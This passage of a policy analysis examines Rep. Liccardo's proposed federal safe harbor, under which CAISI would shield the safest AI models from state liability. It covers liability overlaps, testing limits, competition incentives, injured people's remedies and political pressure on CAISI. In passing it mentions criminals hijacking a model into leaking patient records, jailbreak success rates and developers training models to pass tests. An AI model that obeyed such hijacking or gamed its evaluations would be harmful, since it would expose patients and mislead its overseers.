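Suppose a model qualifies for the safe harbor on cybersecurity but not on privacy. If criminals tricked it into helping them break into a hospital's computers, the safe harbor would block the hospital from suing the developer under state law. If the model instead revealed a patient's records to another user, the patient could still sue, because the developer had not earned protection on privacy. The case would be harder if criminals hijacked the model while it was working for the hospital and made it hand over patient records. The developer would call this a cybersecurity failure, but the patients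 would say it was a privacy failure. Unless the bill contained a rule for such overlaps, courts would have to create one.

Liccardo also left open whether the safe harbor would lift duties such as SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. He offered protection from "liability under state law", which could mean only claims for damages after someone suffers harm. It could also cover the civil penalties with which California enforces SB 53, and without those penalties the state could do little to make a company comply. His complaint about a "minefield" of conflicting state safety laws supports the broader reading.

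But the broad reading fits poorly with the rest of the plan. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks in general, whereas the safe harbor would protect a particular model against one kind of claim. A company that qualified for the safe harbor on cybersecurity would presumably still have to tell California how it keeps its models from helping to make biological weapons. CAISI could also use the documents published under SB 53 to judge developers, so rewarding companies by letting them stop publishing would make little sense. A sentence in the bill preserving state disclosure rules could settle the question.

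It is also unclear how the plan relates to the three preconditions for preemption that Liccardo's office set out that spring. In the May article, he did not make the safe harbor conditional on any of them.

### Whether models are too opaque to regulate

Liccardo is doubtful about testing and guardrails because even developers cannot predict or explain everything an AI model does. He concluded that since government cannot make AI safer itself, it should give companies a strong reason to do so.

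If tests are too unreliable for a regulator, however, CAISI may struggle to use them to identify the safest models. This is the plan's most serious difficulty, though comparing models is in one respect easier than regulating them. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to "jailbreak" each of two models, or trick it into ignoring its guardrails, and succeed five times with one and 200 times with the other. The result is decent evidence that the first model resists jailbreaking better, though it does not prove that the model is safe. Such a comparison still fails when the test misses a danger that both models share, or when a developer trains its model to do well on the test.

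CAISI could also assess what companies do instead of how their models perform. It could check how well a developer protects a model from theft, or how much time outside experts were given to attack it before release. Liccardo's wording allows this, since he asked CAISI to define best "practices". But CAISI would then be checking companies against a list of precautions, which is close to what he calls regulation. It would differ only in that leading companies would in effect write the list and nobody would have to follow it.

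The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan bill, proposes a different policy for the same problem. It argues that the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and that the government should license private verifiers so that the science develops quickly. It also argues that verification should be mandatory for the most powerful models because catastrophic risks are too serious to leave to choice. It is more persuasive than Liccardo on that last point, because a developer that did not care about state liability could ignore his referee, and such a developer might well be among the least careful.

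### Whether companies would compete on safety

Liccardo expects a "race to the top" because he thinks AI companies care most about beating their competitors and avoiding liability. A safe harbor would appeal to both motives. The company with the safest model would escape lawsuits that its rivals still faced, and the rivals would have to improve to catch up.

How hard developers competed to build safer models would depend on details Liccardo has not supplied. If only the safest model in a category qualified, the safe harbor would be valuable, but most companies might give up on it. If every model near the top qualified, the leader would have little reason to improve further, except that CAISI might then raise the bar and take the safe harbor away from its rivals. That could be a real incentive, but only if CAISI acted quickly. Developers would also want to know whether a model that qualified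 in January would lose its protection when the bar rose in June. They would value the safe harbor less if it could vanish within months, but making it permanent would give them no reason to keep improving an old model.

The best practice in the industry may also be inadequate. If no company knew how to stop an unsupervised AI agent from causing serious harm, one of them would still be the best at it and could earn protection from liability for that harm. Liccardo's reply is that the standard would rise, but it would rise only when some company did better, which does not help if no company can improve. CAISI would need the power to declare that no company yet qualifies in a category. Liccardo did not mention such a minimum, and adding one would bring back some of the fixed rules he hopes to avoid. The Almanac described him as wanting to defer to technology companies on safety "to a large degree",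 which is fair in that they would set the standard, although CAISI would decide who had met it.

Liability also gives companies a weaker incentive to prevent the largest risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, so its incentive to prevent a disaster that costs far more than that would not be proportionate to the harm. Liability should work better for fraud, privacy violations and ordinary security failures, where damages are large enough to matter to a company and it can still pay them.

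### What the reward is worth

The plan depends on state law remaining a threat to developers. Liccardo accepts this and expects public wariness of AI to keep pushing governors and legislators to "get tough" on the largest companies, which would make the safe harbor more attractive. He therefore needs states to keep regulating AI, which many supporters of preemption want to stop. If most models qualified for the safe harbor, legislators might lose interest in writing laws that no longer applied to those models, and developers would gain less from qualifying.

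Relief from the existing state laws on frontier models would not alone persuade many companies to redesign their models. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Large developers can comply with these rules fairly cheaply. Winshell reported that California's legislators had also given up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed.

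Ordinary injury law is a bigger worry for developers. Every state lets people sue over negligence, and most hold manufacturers responsible for defective products, whether or not the legislature has passed any AI laws. A safe harbor that covered these claims could be worth a great deal to developers, but largely because it would take the claims away from people injured by their products. Liccardo has not said whether he means to cover them, and that is probably the most consequential choice in the bill.

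Other federal legislation could also weaken the incentive. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would cover all AI developers, however safe their models are, so none would need to earn relief from the state rules it displaced. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley sponsored, would let people sue developers under federal law, according to Steptoe. A safe harbor from state liability would not block those suits unless Congress extended it to cover them.

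### What injured people would have left

If the safe harbor covered injury claims, someone harmed by a qualifying model might have no case against its developer. They could still sue the bank or hospital that used the model, if it had been careless. Federal agencies would continue to supervise those businesses, as Liccardo pointed out, but supervision does not necessarily compensate anyone. His March version treated injured people better, because a court that consults expert standards on negligence can still find for the plaintiff but has to dismiss a claim it finds preempted.

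Medical device manufacturers can already, in a sense, earn preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state injury claims over the safety of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) full premarket approval. To approve a device, the FDA must find reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, whereas CAISI would check only whether a model matched the best of its competitors. Liccardo believes that nobody can yet reliably judge AI products the way the FDA judges devices, so the case for barring injury claims is weaker for AI than for approved medical devices.

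California legislators have considered a more limited exchange. The original 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have allowed private organizations approved by the state attorney general to certify AI models. In suits over personal injury or property damage, developers of certified models would have gained an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise and prove. They would still have been subject to other states' laws, which only Congress could preempt. The private certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient. CAISI would not have that commercial motive, though it would face more political pressure.

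Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would require less of AI developers. It would give them a safe harbor from some civil suits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* described this as "transparency as the price of limited liability". This condition is much easier to administer than Liccardo's because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. But a company could meet it with an unsafe model, whereas Liccardo's condition would reward safety itself, if CAISI can measure it.

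### Political pressure on CAISI

Liccardo recognized that an administration might misuse CAISI. He wrote that any legislation must include strong whistleblower protections and "fire walls on political influence", which he said mattered particularly under Trump. He had already seen the government punish Anthropic over its safety rules. The AI company had tried to prevent the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). In March, Liccardo proposed an amendment to forbid agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm U.S. citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails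 committee vote* (2026).

On June 12, three weeks after Liccardo's article appeared, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Liccardo, Obernolte, Lieu and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, wrote to Lutnick to ask about the department's legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access. They worried that the action could restrict the use of advanced models even within the United States and set a precedent for other developers. They also asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Liccardo's office.

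CAISI belongs to the same department, and its decisions about the safe harbor would raise the same questions, although the letter did not concern CAISI's conduct or mention earned preemption. A company that lost its protection would want to know what standard it had failed and what evidence CAISI had used. If the bill required CAISI to publish both, outsiders would be more likely to spot a decision made for political reasons. Whistleblower protections would also help, but only after something has gone wrong and someone is willing to report it.

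A firewall could stop the commerce secretary from overruling CAISI's findings on a particular model. It would offer less protection if the secretary could still choose and dismiss CAISI's director or cut its staff. The bipartisan body that Liccardo described in March would have been better able to resist such pressure, particularly if its members had served fixed terms. Independence would matter more under his safe harbor, because an administration that controlled CAISI could expose a company it disliked to lawsuits in every state while protecting its competitors.
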